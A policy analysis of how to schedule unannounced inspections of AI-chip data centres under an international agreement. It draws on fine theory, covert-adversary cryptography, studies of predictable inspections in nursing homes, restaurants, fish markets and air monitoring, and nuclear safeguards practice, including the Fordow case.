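Raising the fine costs less than adding visits, so the economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that fines should be as high as possible, with few inspections. Others later objected that a higher fine also gives violators more reason to spend money on hiding. Dechenaux and Samuel (2016), in *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections*, model a regulator that weighs the costs and benefits to society and a firm that can pay to make detection less likely. They find that the best fine is always the maximum under surprise inspections, but may be lower under announced ones.

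At the data centre, an operator with 12 hours' notice can conceal the tampering by hiring a second crew, which halves the restoration time and reduces the chance of detection to zero. If the extra crew costs less than *G*, the violation is profitable however large the fine, because the operator never has to pay it. An agreement that allows long notice therefore cannot make up for it with severe penalties. Without notice, the second crew brings little benefit, and the fine can again deter the operator.

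In *Announced or Surprise Inspections and Oligopoly Competition*, Dechenaux and Samuel (2019) model competing firms that choose whether to comply. In their model, surprise inspections bring more compliance than announced ones only under some conditions.

### Covert violators and findings that they can explain away

Much of the case for modest odds of inspection comes from an idea in cryptography. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell describe a party that will cheat in any way it can but does not want to be caught. They call the guaranteed chance of catching an attempt the *deterrence factor*. In their basic protocol, one party prepares two copies of an encrypted computation and the other opens one at random to check it, which catches a cheat half the time. Ten copies raise the chance to 90%. This takes far less computation than making cheating impossible, but Aumann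 and Lindell stress that an attempt can still succeed.

Cankaya applies the idea to AI agreements between rival states. A covert violator has to stay hidden every time it cheats, so an inspector can combine several imperfect checks until cheating is no longer worth the risk. Cankaya concludes that covert violators are far easier to defend against than openly hostile parties, which can attack as often as they like.

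The argument assumes that catching a violator leads to a penalty, but a mismatch in the records may also come from a bit flipped by a cosmic ray or a flaw in the checking software. An operator that expects to pass off a finding as a fault has less to fear. If it can explain away half of all findings, the inspector needs twice as many visits, or 5.4 a year instead of 2.7 for a threshold of 20%. But an inspector who treats every fault as cheating could soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya cites the mistaken claims that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous evidence.

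The number of suspicious chips found in a visit helps distinguish tampering from honest faults. If one honest chip in 10,000 has a fault that looks like tampering, an inspector who checks 500 chips will find at least one such fault in 4.9% of visits to honest operators. If one suspicious chip is enough for an accusation, 60 visits a year across 20 honest sites will lead to about three false accusations a year. Requiring at least two suspicious chips in the same visit reduces this to about one false accusation every 14 years.

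The stricter rule has almost no effect on *q* when the operator has 4,800 modified chips, since a sample of 500 would contain about 48 of them. If the operator has restored all but 200, the rule lowers *q* from 87% to 60%, and with 23 hours' notice the inspector needs 4.6 visits a year instead of 3.2 to reach the 20% threshold. Alternatively, the inspector can respond to a single suspicious chip by immediately checking 2,000 more, while keeping the staff away from the machines. This should turn up about eight more modified chips if there are 200, and most likely none if the first was an innocent fault.

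False alarms also weaken the incentive to comply, because an honest operator may be penalized too. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, find that under reasonable assumptions the operator still complies when false alarms are possible and the inspector announces the procedure in advance. In the example, the effect on the threshold is small. If 5% of visits to honest operators ended in the full penalty, an inspector whose visits never miss a violation would need a 20.8% chance of visiting during the window instead of 20%. Honest operators' losses are a bigger problem. With three visits a year and a penalty of 4*G*, they would lose an average of 0.6*G* a year to false accusations, which might keep them out of the agreement.

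Cankaya proposes testing the system beforehand to learn which faults are common, and agreeing on a series of steps, each requiring more disclosure than the last, that ends in a finding of either error or malice. The draft leaves open what those steps should be.

Cryptographers have a related problem, since a victim of cheating may know what happened but be unable to convince anyone else. *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (2015) describes this as an obstacle to using covert security in many practical settings. In *Calling out Cheaters*, Asharov and Orlandi (2012) proposed protocols that give the victim proof others can check. They argue that public humiliation and legal consequences deter so strongly that a small chance of detection is then enough. In the example, if public proof raised the loss from 4*G* to 9*G*, the visits needed would fall from 2.7 to 1.3 a year.

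It is harder to prove who altered a chip than who sent a digital message, because a cryptographic signature ties a message to its sender, while altered code does not show who changed it. Both sides could seal a suspicious chip on the spot and send it to a neutral laboratory, which would at least establish that the change was deliberate. The operator could still blame the manufacturer or a rogue employee. An agreement could hold operators responsible for altered chips, whoever altered them, but honest operators would then bear the risk of sabotage by their own staff.

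## Keeping the dates unpredictable: evidence from inspected industries

A constant-hazard schedule protects against reversible tampering only while the operator cannot guess the inspection dates. Many unannounced inspections are still easy to predict, and studies of nursing homes, restaurants, fish markets and air monitors show how the people being inspected exploit this.

### How unannounced visits become predictable

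US law requires state inspectors to visit every nursing home without warning, at least once every 15 months and about once a year on average. These limits leave inspectors little freedom to vary the dates. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi report in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (2026) that 74% of inspections take place 40 to 60 weeks after the previous one, so a home that has just been inspected can expect several months without another inspection.

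An annual quota has a similar effect even if the inspector draws the dates fairly. Suppose an inspector visits each site once per calendar year, on a day drawn at random. A visit soon after the last one is then rare, because it takes a late date in one year and an early date in the next. The longer a site has waited, the likelier a visit becomes:

| Days since the last visit | Chance of a visit in the next 30 days, one random day per calendar year | Same chance under a constant hazard rate |
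|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1% | 8% |
| 180 | 5% | 8% |
| 360 | 16% | 8% |
| 540 | 31% | 8% |

An operator who also takes the date into account does even better. If the year's one inspection comes on 10 January, the operator can tamper with chips for the rest of the year without expecting another.

Operators can also predict inspection dates from inspectors' travel. An inspector who checks several sites on one trip warns all but the first. Operators can expect fewer inspections on public holidays, when inspectors tend to stay at home. Somebody who knows the date may also tell the operator.

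### Testing a schedule with its hazard rate

Anyone with a list of past visits can check whether their timing helps predict the next one. For each week after a visit, the hazard rate is the share of sites visited that week, among those that had not been visited again by the start of it. If the rate stays flat over time, knowing when the last visit happened doesn't help operators predict the next. If it starts near zero and climbs, operators can tell that another visit is unlikely soon after the last one.

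Gandhi and colleagues drew this plot for nine US inspection schemes, covering nursing homes, New York restaurants, mines, two kinds of subsidised housing, and makers of drugs, biological medicines, tobacco and food. In all nine, the time since the last visit was a good guide to whether the next was close. For nursing homes, the hazard rate stays near zero until about week 35 and then rises steeply.

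An AI chip inspector could run the same test with fairly few visits. If 20 data centres get a total of 60 visits a year at a constant hazard rate, about 13 of the gaps between visits to the same site should be shorter than 30 days. The chance of no gap that short is about one in three million, so a year without one would show that the inspectors avoid returning early. The inspector should also test for patterns by weekday, by season and by which other sites had a visit that week.

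Minimum gaps between visits show up in the plot as a stretch at zero, which the operator can use for violations. Maximum gaps also weaken inspections, but the effect is harder to see. Suppose an agreement says that no site may go more than 180 days without a visit, and the inspector still averages three visits a year. The inspector now has to visit on day 180 if no visit has happened sooner, so keeping the same average means lowering the hazard rate on all earlier days from 1/120 to about 1/206. About 42% of visits then fall on day 180, when every operator is expecting one. The chance of catching a 30-day violation that starts right after a visit drops from 22.1% to 13.6%.

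With a maximum gap of 360 days instead, the chance is still 21%, because few sites would wait that long anyway. An agreement that needs a maximum for political reasons should therefore set that maximum at several times the average gap.

### Nursing homes between inspections

Researchers can rarely see what firms do when no inspector is there. Nursing homes are an exception because they must report each care worker's daily hours from payroll records. Gandhi and colleagues combined these records for 2017 to 2019 with patients' clinical assessments and deaths from 2013 to 2019 and inspection results from 2006 to 2019.

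The researchers combined nine measures into an index of effort. Seven concern staffing, such as nursing hours per resident and weekend hours. The other two are the share of residents who are not physically restrained and the share who are not given antipsychotic drugs. The index mostly follows total staff hours. The researchers compared each home with itself at different points between inspections, adjusting for nationwide changes from week to week.

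A home's effort jumps while inspectors are in the building. It stays somewhat raised for about 20 weeks, during which inspectors may return to check whether the home has corrected its faults, and falls as soon as the last follow-up visit is over. It then stays flat through the middle of the cycle and rises again as the next inspection becomes likely. Homes in states with shorter cycles raise their effort more quickly.

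Patients' survival follows the same pattern. Gandhi and colleagues estimate that raising effort by one standard deviation lowers mortality by 5.4%. Changes in who lived in the homes do not seem to explain the pattern, since survival predicted from patients' health before admission hardly changed over the cycle.

Raising the risk of inspection from zero to a low level also increases effort more than adding the same amount to a risk that is already high. Spreading the risk evenly over time should therefore raise average effort, which is consistent with the theory that favours a constant hazard rate.

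To estimate by how much, Gandhi and colleagues built a model in which each home chooses its effort every week. More effort costs more, and changing it quickly costs extra, because the home has to recruit, pay overtime or cut shifts. If an inspection comes, the result depends mainly on recent effort. The regulator learns about the home's quality from each inspection, but the knowledge goes out of date. They chose the costs so that the model reproduced the observed rise in effort, and then changed the hazard rate:

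| Timing and number of inspections | Lives saved per year, compared with no inspections | Regulator's information about quality |
|---|---|---|
| Fully predictable, current number | 771 | 56.3% |
| Current timing, current number | 886 | 56.3% |
| Constant hazard, current number | 978 | 54.8% |
| Current timing, 25% more | 1,112 | 58.9% |
| Constant hazard, 25% more | 1,225 | 56.8% |

In the last column, 100% would mean that the regulator always knew a home's exact quality. A constant hazard rate saves 10% more lives than the current timing, the same gain as from 10% more inspections, but gives the regulator 2.7% less information because some homes wait longer for a visit. Fixed dates save 12.9% fewer lives than the current timing and add almost no information.

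These figures come from a model, and Gandhi and colleagues never observed homes under a constant hazard rate. The size of the estimates also depends on modelling choices, though their direction was the same in the November 2025 version of the paper. There, Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2025) put the gain from unpredictable timing at 12.2% and the loss from fixed dates at 16.5%.

A gain of 10% is probably a poor guide to how much unpredictable dates would help with AI chips. Hiring and training good staff takes time, so a nursing home has to start improving weeks before a likely visit, and patients benefit even when the timing is predictable. An operator who can restore chips in a day could wait until the day before, and so would gain far more from knowing the date.

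### Air pollution under a published calendar

Air monitoring in the United States is a closer parallel to a violation that the operator stops during an inspection. Counties have to keep particle pollution below national limits. Measuring it takes staff and laboratory work, so many monitors run only every sixth day and don't record what factories emit on the other five. The Environmental Protection Agency publishes the monitoring calendar before the year begins.

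In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite measurements from 2001 to 2013 to compare air pollution on monitored and unmonitored days. Around monitors that ran every sixth day, particle pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days than on the other five, about the same as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. Pollution did not differ among the five unmonitored days. The monitoring calendar is the likely cause, since nothing else in the weather or the economy follows a six-day cycle. Consistent with this, Zou found no gap around monitors that ran every day, and the gap disappeared where a six-day monitor closed.

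The gap varied with a county's recent air quality. It was over 7% when recent readings had come close to the limit and almost zero when the air had been good. After a monitor closed, pollution rose on the days it used to cover, which suggests that polluters had been cutting back on those days rather than moving emissions to other days.

Local governments may have helped lower pollution on monitored days. Penalties for dirty air fall on whole counties, which can lose highway funding, so officials who were supposed to keep the air clean had a reason to improve the readings instead. Zou found that 346 cities and metropolitan areas were 10% more likely on monitored days to issue public air quality warnings, which ask residents to pollute less.

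Random monitoring days would have closed this loophole, but the agency chose a fixed cycle, partly to avoid the administrative cost of random ones. Daily monitoring would also have closed it. The agency estimated in 1993 that this would cost about $41,000 a year per site instead of $21,000.

### A field experiment in Chilean fish markets

The best direct test of predictable against unpredictable visits comes from Chile, which bans the sale of hake, a popular fish, every September, when the fish reproduce. For *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) worked with the national fish service in September 2015. Vendors move between street markets in groups on set weekdays. The researchers randomly assigned 83 of the 106 groups to enforcement visits and left 23 without. Inspectors visited 39 groups on a regular schedule, such as Monday and Wednesday at nine, and 44 on days that changed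 from week to week. A vendor caught with hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

Vendors would hardly admit to selling illegal fish, so the researchers sent trained shoppers to try to buy it. Compared with the groups that had no visits, the results were as follows:

| Kind of enforcement | Change in the share of stalls selling hake | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
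| Predictable visits | −6 percentage points | No |
| Unpredictable visits | −19 points | Yes |
| One visit a week | −16 points | Borderline |
| Two visits a week | −7 points | No |

The difference between predictable and unpredictable visits was significant (p = 0.036), but the difference between one visit and two was not (p = 0.28). The trial therefore does not establish that frequent visits do harm, though it gives a reason to doubt that they always help. *Anticipated Monitoring, Inhibited Detection, and Diminished Deterrence* (Makofske, 2024) mentions a similar result from an experiment in India, where doubling the number of environmental inspections at factories led to more citations but no fall in average emissions.

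Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak suggest that vendors who were visited more often learned how the inspectors worked. Some vendors hid the hake in a cooler behind the price board. Others put it on ice and claimed to have bought it in August, before the ban, and inspectors rarely fined them. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls that still sold hake in areas with enforcement were doing one or the other. Vendors also sold more in the markets and on the weekdays that inspectors had not visited. This last comparison is not experimental, because the fish service chose those markets itself.

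A chip inspector faces the same problem, because every visit shows the operator which instruments the team carries, which racks it opens and which excuses it accepts. Random dates don't prevent this, so the inspector also has to vary the checks. Otherwise, the detection probability per visit will fall as the operator learns.

In Chile, unpredictable visits cost more because inspectors had to be on call for longer. Even so, J-PAL's *Protecting Fisheries through Enforcement and Information Campaigns in Chile*, a summary by a research network that runs randomised trials, rates infrequent, unpredictable visits as the most cost-effective option. The fish service later made its choice of markets less predictable.

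### Restaurants that know the inspector is coming

During the pandemic, health inspectors in Maricopa County, Arizona, switched to video calls for kitchens serving vulnerable people, such as those in hospitals and nursing homes, and had to arrange the calls in advance. Most other kitchens continued to receive surprise visits. Makofske compared 505 establishments that had video inspections with 9,663 that did not, using almost 103,000 inspections from 2018 to 2022.

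A video inspector might miss a dirty floor, which would make the kitchen look better even if nobody had prepared for the call. Makofske therefore looked first at five rules that staff had to demonstrate on camera with a thermometer or test strip. Video inspections found 53% fewer violations of these rules, and most of that drop appeared in the first round of video inspections. The drop vanished when surprise visits returned, so the kitchens had apparently been fixing problems just before the call.

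The first surprise visits after the period of scheduled inspections also found 28% more violations of all kinds than before the pandemic measures. The kitchens had got used to scheduled inspections and had not yet adjusted to surprise ones. Long notice had let kitchens hide violations on the day of an inspection and had also led them to break the rules more often the rest of the time.

A casino or shopping mall in Las Vegas may contain a dozen restaurants, and an inspector often checks several in one trip, so the first inspection warns the others. In *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises*, Makofske (2020) used 8,375 inspections of 1,312 restaurants to compare each restaurant's results when it was inspected first with its results when it was inspected later in a trip. When inspected first, a restaurant received 21% more penalty points and 31% more citations for the violations most directly linked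 to food poisoning, which shows that a few hours' warning or less was enough to tidy up.

The difference was concentrated in violations that staff could correct quickly. Makofske found no significant difference for the most serious hazards, such as an interruption of a basic service. These hazards are rare, which makes a difference hard to detect, but many would also take longer to fix than the warning allowed. The same comparison applies to chip tampering, where the notice given can be compared with the time needed to undo the tampering.

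### Do inspected firms get tip-offs?

Even a perfectly random inspection date is useless if the data centre's operator learns it in advance. Suppose the operator learns of half of all visits a day ahead. Undoing the tampering takes a day, so those visits find nothing, and the chance of catching a 30-day violation with three visits a year falls from 22.1% to 11.8%.

Whether nursing homes get such tip-offs is disputed. In a preliminary draft, *Gaming of Quality Inspection*, Huang and Hirth (2015) matched daily staffing in Oklahoma with 633 inspection dates and found 6.3% more staff per patient on inspection days. The increase grew from 5.0% to 7.9% after the government began publishing star ratings. They conclude that homes can anticipate the inspection precisely. They also warn of selection bias, because the draft did not yet include records from the 30% to 50% of homes that had filed on paper.

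Extra staff on the day of an inspection do not prove a leak, though, because a manager can phone for help once the inspectors arrive. Gandhi and colleagues obtained inspection start dates through a freedom of information request and found that staffing rose sharply once an inspection began but not in the days before. The public records give only the day an inspection ends, typically about five days after it starts, so staff added after the inspectors arrived can look like preparation. Homes also did worse when an inspection came earlier than usual, which would be surprising if they knew the date.

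Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, are more cautious. They too found extra staff and fewer new admissions during inspections, and nearly all these changes ended as soon as the inspectors left. But inspectors do not have to report start dates, and the dates they do report can be wrong. They add that homes often set their rotas in advance, so a rise in staffing that begins with the inspection could still result from a warning. Some other changes, such as vaccinating residents, peaked earlier than staffing did.

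On balance, the evidence suggests that most homes respond to the general risk of an inspection and do not know the date. It cannot rule out leaks to some homes, because a few well-connected ones would barely change a large average. For chip inspections, though, one well-connected operator may be the only one that matters.

Inspection dates can leak through bribes. *Announced vs. surprise inspections with tipping-off* is a theoretical study of a corruptible inspector who can sell a warning to the firm. In one of its examples, eliminating bribes lowers compliance unless the inspector's pay goes up, because the regulator may have to inspect less often to remove the temptation.

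### What carries over to a deliberate violator

The kitchens and nursing homes mostly cut corners to save money, and the fish vendors faced a fine of two weeks' earnings. Their response to the risk of a visit is therefore little help in estimating how many visits would deter a state that badly wants a forbidden AI model, and the 10% and 19-point gains do not carry over to chip inspections.

The evidence on how quickly people exploit a pattern transfers better. Kitchens exploited one at their first scheduled inspection and fish vendors within a month, with no analysts and little at stake. A large firm or a state could record every visit, use the dates to estimate how likely an inspection is on a given day, and watch the inspectors' travel. It would be unwise to assume that such an operator would miss similar patterns.

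Concealment would also be harder to measure with AI chips. In other inspected industries, researchers could compare inspection results with payrolls, satellite images or shoppers' reports, but an inspector of AI chips may have no second source.

The air quality warnings suggest a further difficulty when a state runs the data centre. The officials who issue visas, provide escorts and guard the gate then work for the party under inspection, and need no bribe to tip off the operator. The inspector should therefore assume that the operator learns of a visit as soon as any national official does.

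### Who draws the dates, and who may know them

If one body schedules the visits and another makes them, as in German banking supervision, the scheduling body should avoid keeping a list of future dates. It can decide at random each morning whether a visit happens that day, with the same probability every day (a constant hazard rate), so that no one can steal the dates in advance.

That works only if a team can set out at once. If inspectors have to book flights, the bookings reveal the visit in advance. They could instead travel to a region on a fixed schedule and learn only that morning which site, if any, to visit. Where several data halls share a campus, separate teams should enter them at the same time, as Makofske suggests for restaurants in the same building, so that staff in the first hall can't warn the others.

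The scheduling body can also look for leaks of inspection dates. If the inspector has power or maintenance records that the operator cannot rewrite, an unusual number of restarts on the day before visits would suggest a leak. To find the source, the body can give different officials different false dates and see whether a site reacts to one of them.

### Checking a sealed draw

Secret dates create a problem of trust. An honest operator may suspect that the inspector picks on it, and other parties to an agreement may suspect that the inspector spares a friend. A standard cryptographic technique lets all of them check the draw afterwards without seeing it beforehand. It could work like this:

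1. Before the year starts, the scheduling body picks a long random number, keeps it secret and publishes its hash, the kind of fingerprint described earlier for network traffic.
2. Each operator then publishes a random number of its own.
3. Every morning, the scheduling body combines the secret number, the operator's number, the name of the site and the date, and computes a hash of the result. If it falls in the lowest 1/120 of possible values, the team visits that site.
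4. After the year ends, the scheduling body publishes the secret number. Anyone can check it against the fingerprint, recompute the result for every day and compare it with the visits that took place.

The secret number has to be long so that an operator cannot find it by trying every possibility. If the scheduling body published only the hash of a date, an operator could hash all 360 dates and see which one matched. Because the operator also contributes a number to the draw, the scheduling body cannot try different secrets until it finds one that spares a favoured site. The operator cannot steer the draw either, since it chooses its number without knowing the secret.

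Anyone who holds the secret number could work out the whole year's visits, producing the list of dates that the daily draw was meant to avoid. The inspection body can reduce this risk by splitting the number between two officials, who must combine their parts each morning on a machine that reveals only that day's result. It also needs to log visits cancelled for innocent reasons, such as a storm, so that nobody later mistakes the cancellations for favours.

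The check would also expose an inspector who skips visits, because at the end of the year the other parties could count the missed visits at each site.

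## Short-notice access in nuclear safeguards and arms control

Even when inspections are unpredictable, inspectors must reach the equipment before the operator undoes any tampering. Nuclear inspectors and states have argued over this problem since the 1970s, especially at gas centrifuge plants, the closest parallel to a data centre whose operator can modify and restore its chips.

### Getting into the cascade halls

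Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors use uranium with 3% to 5%. A gas centrifuge raises the share by spinning uranium gas, but each machine raises it only slightly, so a plant pipes hundreds or thousands of them together in *cascades*. By changing how the gas flows between machines, an operator could make *highly enriched* uranium, with 20% uranium-235 or more, and later change the plant back. *Deterring Nuclear Proliferation* (Rosenthal, Fishbone and colleagues, 2019), a textbook on IAEA safeguards, explains that the difficulty of doing this depends on the pipework, for instance on whether electronically controlled valves can redirect the gas.

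Inspectors therefore wanted to see the cascades, but the owners wanted to keep their designs secret. The owners had good reason, since Pakistan had based its weapons programme on centrifuge technology that A. Q. Khan stole from a Dutch plant in 1974. *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017) reports that disagreements, particularly over access to sensitive areas, delayed a standard inspection approach for more than a decade.

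The project in Walker's title ran from November 1980 to March 1983. It brought together the IAEA, Euratom (the European nuclear inspectorate), the United States, Japan, Australia, and the three countries that shared the Urenco centrifuge business: Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands. Even those three could not easily agree, and by late 1981 Britain and West Germany feared that the Dutch would make their own deal with the inspectors for the plant at Almelo.

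The project settled on *limited-frequency unannounced access*. *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections* (Boyer, Gordon and Jo, 2006) describes the terms. Inspectors can ask to enter the cascade halls during an announced inspection or on a random, unannounced visit, and the operator must let them in within two hours. At plants with a capacity up to about 1,000 tonnes of separative work a year (the industry's measure of enrichment effort), the parties expected inspectors to enter the halls 4 to 12 times a year. They also expected 12 to 15 routine visits a year to the areas outside the halls, where inspectors check the declared uranium.

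### Why two hours, and why 4 to 12 visits

Notice was needed largely to protect secrets. In *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access*, a US contribution to the project, Gordon, Stewart and colleagues (1981) considered having plant staff carry sealed radiation detectors through the halls while the inspector waited outside. This would have required no significant notice, because the inspector would have seen nothing sensitive. But they thought it might not be workable, since the inspector would need some way to prove where the staff had taken the detectors.

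Two hours' notice gives an operator time to cover sensitive parts. As with chips, this notice does little to weaken the inspection unless the operator can undo the violation in that time, for instance by switching valves.

Gordon and colleagues narrowed 290 combinations of instruments, locations and purposes to ten strategies. They estimated that inspectors who relied on instruments they carried would have to enter the process buildings weekly to monthly. With fixed radiation monitors inside, quarterly to yearly entry might be enough. These estimates were preliminary, but the range the project later agreed on also runs from quarterly to monthly. Monthly visits match the IAEA's goal of detecting the production of highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235, roughly enough for one bomb, within a month.

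Rosenthal and colleagues estimate that producing that quantity takes 5,000 to 6,000 kg of separative work. A plant with a capacity of 1,000 tonnes of separative work a year could do this in about 20 days with a tenth of its centrifuges. Under a constant-hazard schedule, the chance of such a visit during those 20 days is roughly 20% with 4 visits a year and 48% with 12. The chance is somewhat higher if changing the pipes takes time, and lower if some of the visits fall within announced inspections, when the operator already expects inspectors.

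Plants have since grown. The plant at Gronau, Germany, has a capacity of about 4,100 tonnes, so a tenth of that capacity could do the same work in five days. There would be only a 15% chance that at least one of 12 random visits a year fell within those five days. *Timely Verification at Large-Scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (2017) also concludes that timely detection is a challenge at modern plants. It proposes instruments that run unattended and report remotely, so that a suspicious reading can prompt a quick visit. These instruments would need very low false alarm rates.

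In the 1990s, inspectors also began wiping surfaces in enrichment plants with clean cloths to collect tiny particles of uranium that escape from the process. A laboratory can measure how enriched the particles are. Changing the pipes back does not remove them, so inspectors may detect a violation that ended before the visit. Rosenthal and colleagues caution that a state might prevent this by keeping particles from escaping.

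### The mailbox

Fuel fabrication plants turn enriched uranium into reactor fuel. Cylinders of uranium arrive and finished fuel assemblies leave all the time, so an inspector who comes on set dates never sees items that pass through between visits. The IAEA lacks the staff to station an inspector at every plant. Its early safeguards rules, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), also require it to keep the number, length and intensity of inspections to the minimum needed for effective safeguards.

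The answer was the *short notice random inspection* combined with a "mailbox". It works in four steps:

1. Every day the operator enters the details of each item, such as its weight and enrichment, in a tamper-resistant computer that the inspectors control. The operator cannot change an entry afterwards.
2. The operator keeps the item on site for an agreed holding time before using or shipping it.
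3. Inspectors arrive at random times and open the mailbox.
4. They pick items at random from those still on site and measure them against the entries.

The mailbox makes the operator commit to each day's record before knowing whether anyone will check it, so the days that inspectors check are a fair sample of all days. Without it, an operator could keep false records all year and correct them when an inspection came, and the visit would reveal nothing about other days.

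If an operator makes false entries on one day in five, and an inspector makes 14 random visits a year and can fully check that day's entries on each, the probability that all 14 visits miss the false days is 0.8¹⁴, or 4.4%. Finding no false entries on any visit is therefore good evidence that the operator did not falsify entries this often on the 351 days that nobody checked.

The holding time matters as much as the commitment. A false entry about a cylinder that left yesterday is safe, because there is nothing to measure it against. By keeping the cylinder on site for two weeks, the operator leaves a trace that lasts two weeks, and any visit in that time can find it. Inspectors can therefore trade visits against holding time. Boyer and colleagues worked out four combinations for a centrifuge plant with a capacity of 1,000 tonnes a year. The last column, calculated from their figures, assumes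 that no two visits cover the same cylinder:

| Random visits a year | Holding time | Length of each visit | Share of cylinders on site during a visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 32 days | 5 days | 61% |
| 10 | 20 days | 3 days | 63% |
| 14 | 14 days | 3 days | 65% |
| 18 | 11 days | 2 days | 64% |

To reach the IAEA's 50% detection goal for low-enriched uranium, the inspector then needs a 60% to 80% chance of picking a falsified cylinder if one is on site. With fully random dates, some visits would cover the same cylinders, and the 65% in the third row would fall to about 49%. Boyer and colleagues favour 10 to 14 visits, because operators dislike long holding times and the agency dislikes extra trips.

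They also extend the mailbox to a violation that the Hexapartite project had left out, in which the operator secretly feeds undeclared uranium through the plant. The operator would record every cylinder when connecting or disconnecting it, and random visits would look for cylinders without an entry. If the operator had understated the plant's capacity by a fifth, it would need 19 days to make a significant quantity of undeclared reactor-grade material. It would avoid the two weeks of the annual inventory, which leaves 351 days, so *r* random visits have a detection probability of

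1 − (1 − 19/351)^*r*.

Thirteen visits bring this to just over 50%. The formula for a constant hazard rate gives almost the same number, 12.8. An operator who diverted less of its capacity would need more time and would be easier to catch.

At a data centre, the mailbox could hold a daily list of the machines under repair and the software version on every chip. This would stop an operator from explaining modified chips as a repair it had forgotten to mention, or from rewriting the maintenance log during the notice period. It would not reveal a modified chip that the operator restored before inspectors arrived.

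### Cameras that cover the notice period

Boyer and colleagues noticed that an operator could disconnect undeclared cylinders after an inspection was announced but before the inspectors reached the connection points. They suggested installing cameras there that the IAEA could switch on when it announced a visit. The operator would then have to either leave the cylinders for the inspectors to find or remove them on camera.

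The IAEA planned to rely on cameras in a similar way at German stores for spent reactor fuel. Avenhaus and Krieger describe the plan as it stood in 2010. Until then, inspectors from both the IAEA and Euratom had attended an annual inventory and three routine inspections a year at each store. Under the plan, the IAEA would still attend the inventory but would replace the routine inspections with one random inspection, which each store would have a 20% chance of receiving. The operator and Euratom would get 24 hours' notice, so that Euratom's inspectors could join. On arrival, the inspector would review the camera recordings to check for undeclared activity since the announcement.

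A 20% yearly chance means each store gets one random inspection every five years on average, and one store in three would go five years without any. Across the 12 power plants with their own stores, the IAEA would make 2.4 random inspections a year instead of 36. This can be enough because breaking a cask seal leaves a lasting trace, and because Euratom planned its own interim inspection every year. The same rate would be far too low to catch tampering that an operator can undo in a day.

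Cameras work better for casks that weigh many tonnes than for chips, because an operator can change a chip's software out of sight. Cameras also have to keep working, and Rosenthal and colleagues recall that camera failures at spent fuel pools were a significant problem in the 1980s. At the end of 2016 the IAEA had 1,436 cameras at 266 facilities in 35 states. It also collected data remotely from 122 facilities in 25 states, though states can refuse to let the agency send data off site.

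### Arriving without warning

Surprise is almost impossible in some states. Rosenthal and colleagues point out that airlines send passenger lists to governments, border officials know when an inspector enters the country, and some plants are a long journey from the airport. A state can use its entry rules, or an operator can use its gate procedures, to delay inspectors until the signs of a violation are gone.

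Inspectors who already live nearby can arrive with less notice. The IAEA has field offices in Canada and Japan, and its inspectors can travel freely in much of Europe. At a group of Japanese plutonium plants, resident inspectors make random visits on about two hours' notice and check the stocks against mailbox entries. An agreement on AI chips would probably need resident inspectors too, at least in countries where a visa application alone gives enough notice to undo the tampering.

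### Fordow, January 2023

The best-known recent find at a centrifuge plant came from an unannounced IAEA inspection of Iran's Fordow enrichment plant on 21 January 2023. Two cascades of IR-6 centrifuges, an advanced Iranian model, were producing uranium enriched to as much as 60%. The IAEA told its member states that Iran had connected the cascades in a way substantially different from what it had declared. Iran was supposed to report such a change in advance. It told the agency that it had made the change by mistake, which the United States, Britain, France and Germany called an inadequate explanation.

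The next day the inspectors took samples, and the laboratory found particles in them enriched to 83.7%, close to weapons grade. Iran attributed the particles to unintended fluctuations in enrichment, either when it started producing 60% uranium at Fordow in November 2022 or when staff replaced a feed cylinder. In March 2023 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, announced that Iran had agreed to 50% more inspections at Fordow. By the end of May the agency had concluded that the evidence was not inconsistent with Iran's account, and it had no further questions about the particles at that stage.

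The inspectors found the new connections because they arrived while the connections were still in place. With enough notice, Iran could have changed them back, though it is unclear how long that would have taken. Inspectors would probably have found the particles even on a later visit. Neither finding proves that Iran meant to make weapons-grade uranium, and the case shows how hard it can be to tell a violation from a mistake, even with good physical evidence.

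Access has since become much worse. Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites, including Fordow, in June 2025. The IAEA (2025) reported that by 3 September it had received no accounts of nuclear material from Iran since the attacks. Inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant on 27 and 28 August, but Iran had kept them out of the enrichment plants. The agency warned that the longer it cannot check Iran's declared stocks, the greater the risk that it will be unable to give assurances about them.

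### Notice periods in three treaties

Arms control treaties vary widely in how much notice they require. The Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA wider access in states that accept it, normally requires 24 hours' notice, but only two hours, or exceptionally less, for another building on a site that inspectors are already visiting. New START, which limited US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons until it expired in February 2026, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, with at least 32 hours' notice before inspectors landed in the country. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive at its border, and can then take up to 108 hours to let them inside the perimeter of an undeclared site.

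The last column applies these times to the data centre in the example, where the operator has 4,800 modified chips and restores 200 an hour from the moment it gets notice:

| Arrangement | Time from notice to access | Modified chips left |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge halls, Hexapartite terms | Up to 2 hours | 4,400 |
| Additional Protocol, on a site already under inspection | 2 hours | 4,400 |
| Additional Protocol, elsewhere | 24 hours | 0 |
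| New START | More than 32 hours | 0 |
| Chemical weapons challenge inspection, undeclared site | Up to 120 hours | 0 |

The longer notice periods suit what those treaties govern. Missiles and submarines are large and slow to hide, and each side could watch the other's bases by satellite. Residues may remain in a chemical plant after cleaning. To prevent the host from using the notice period to move weapons, New START also gave it an hour after learning which base the inspectors had chosen to stop moving missiles and other weapons covered by the inspection. Under the chemical weapons rules, the host has to start recording all vehicles leaving the site no later than 12 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country.

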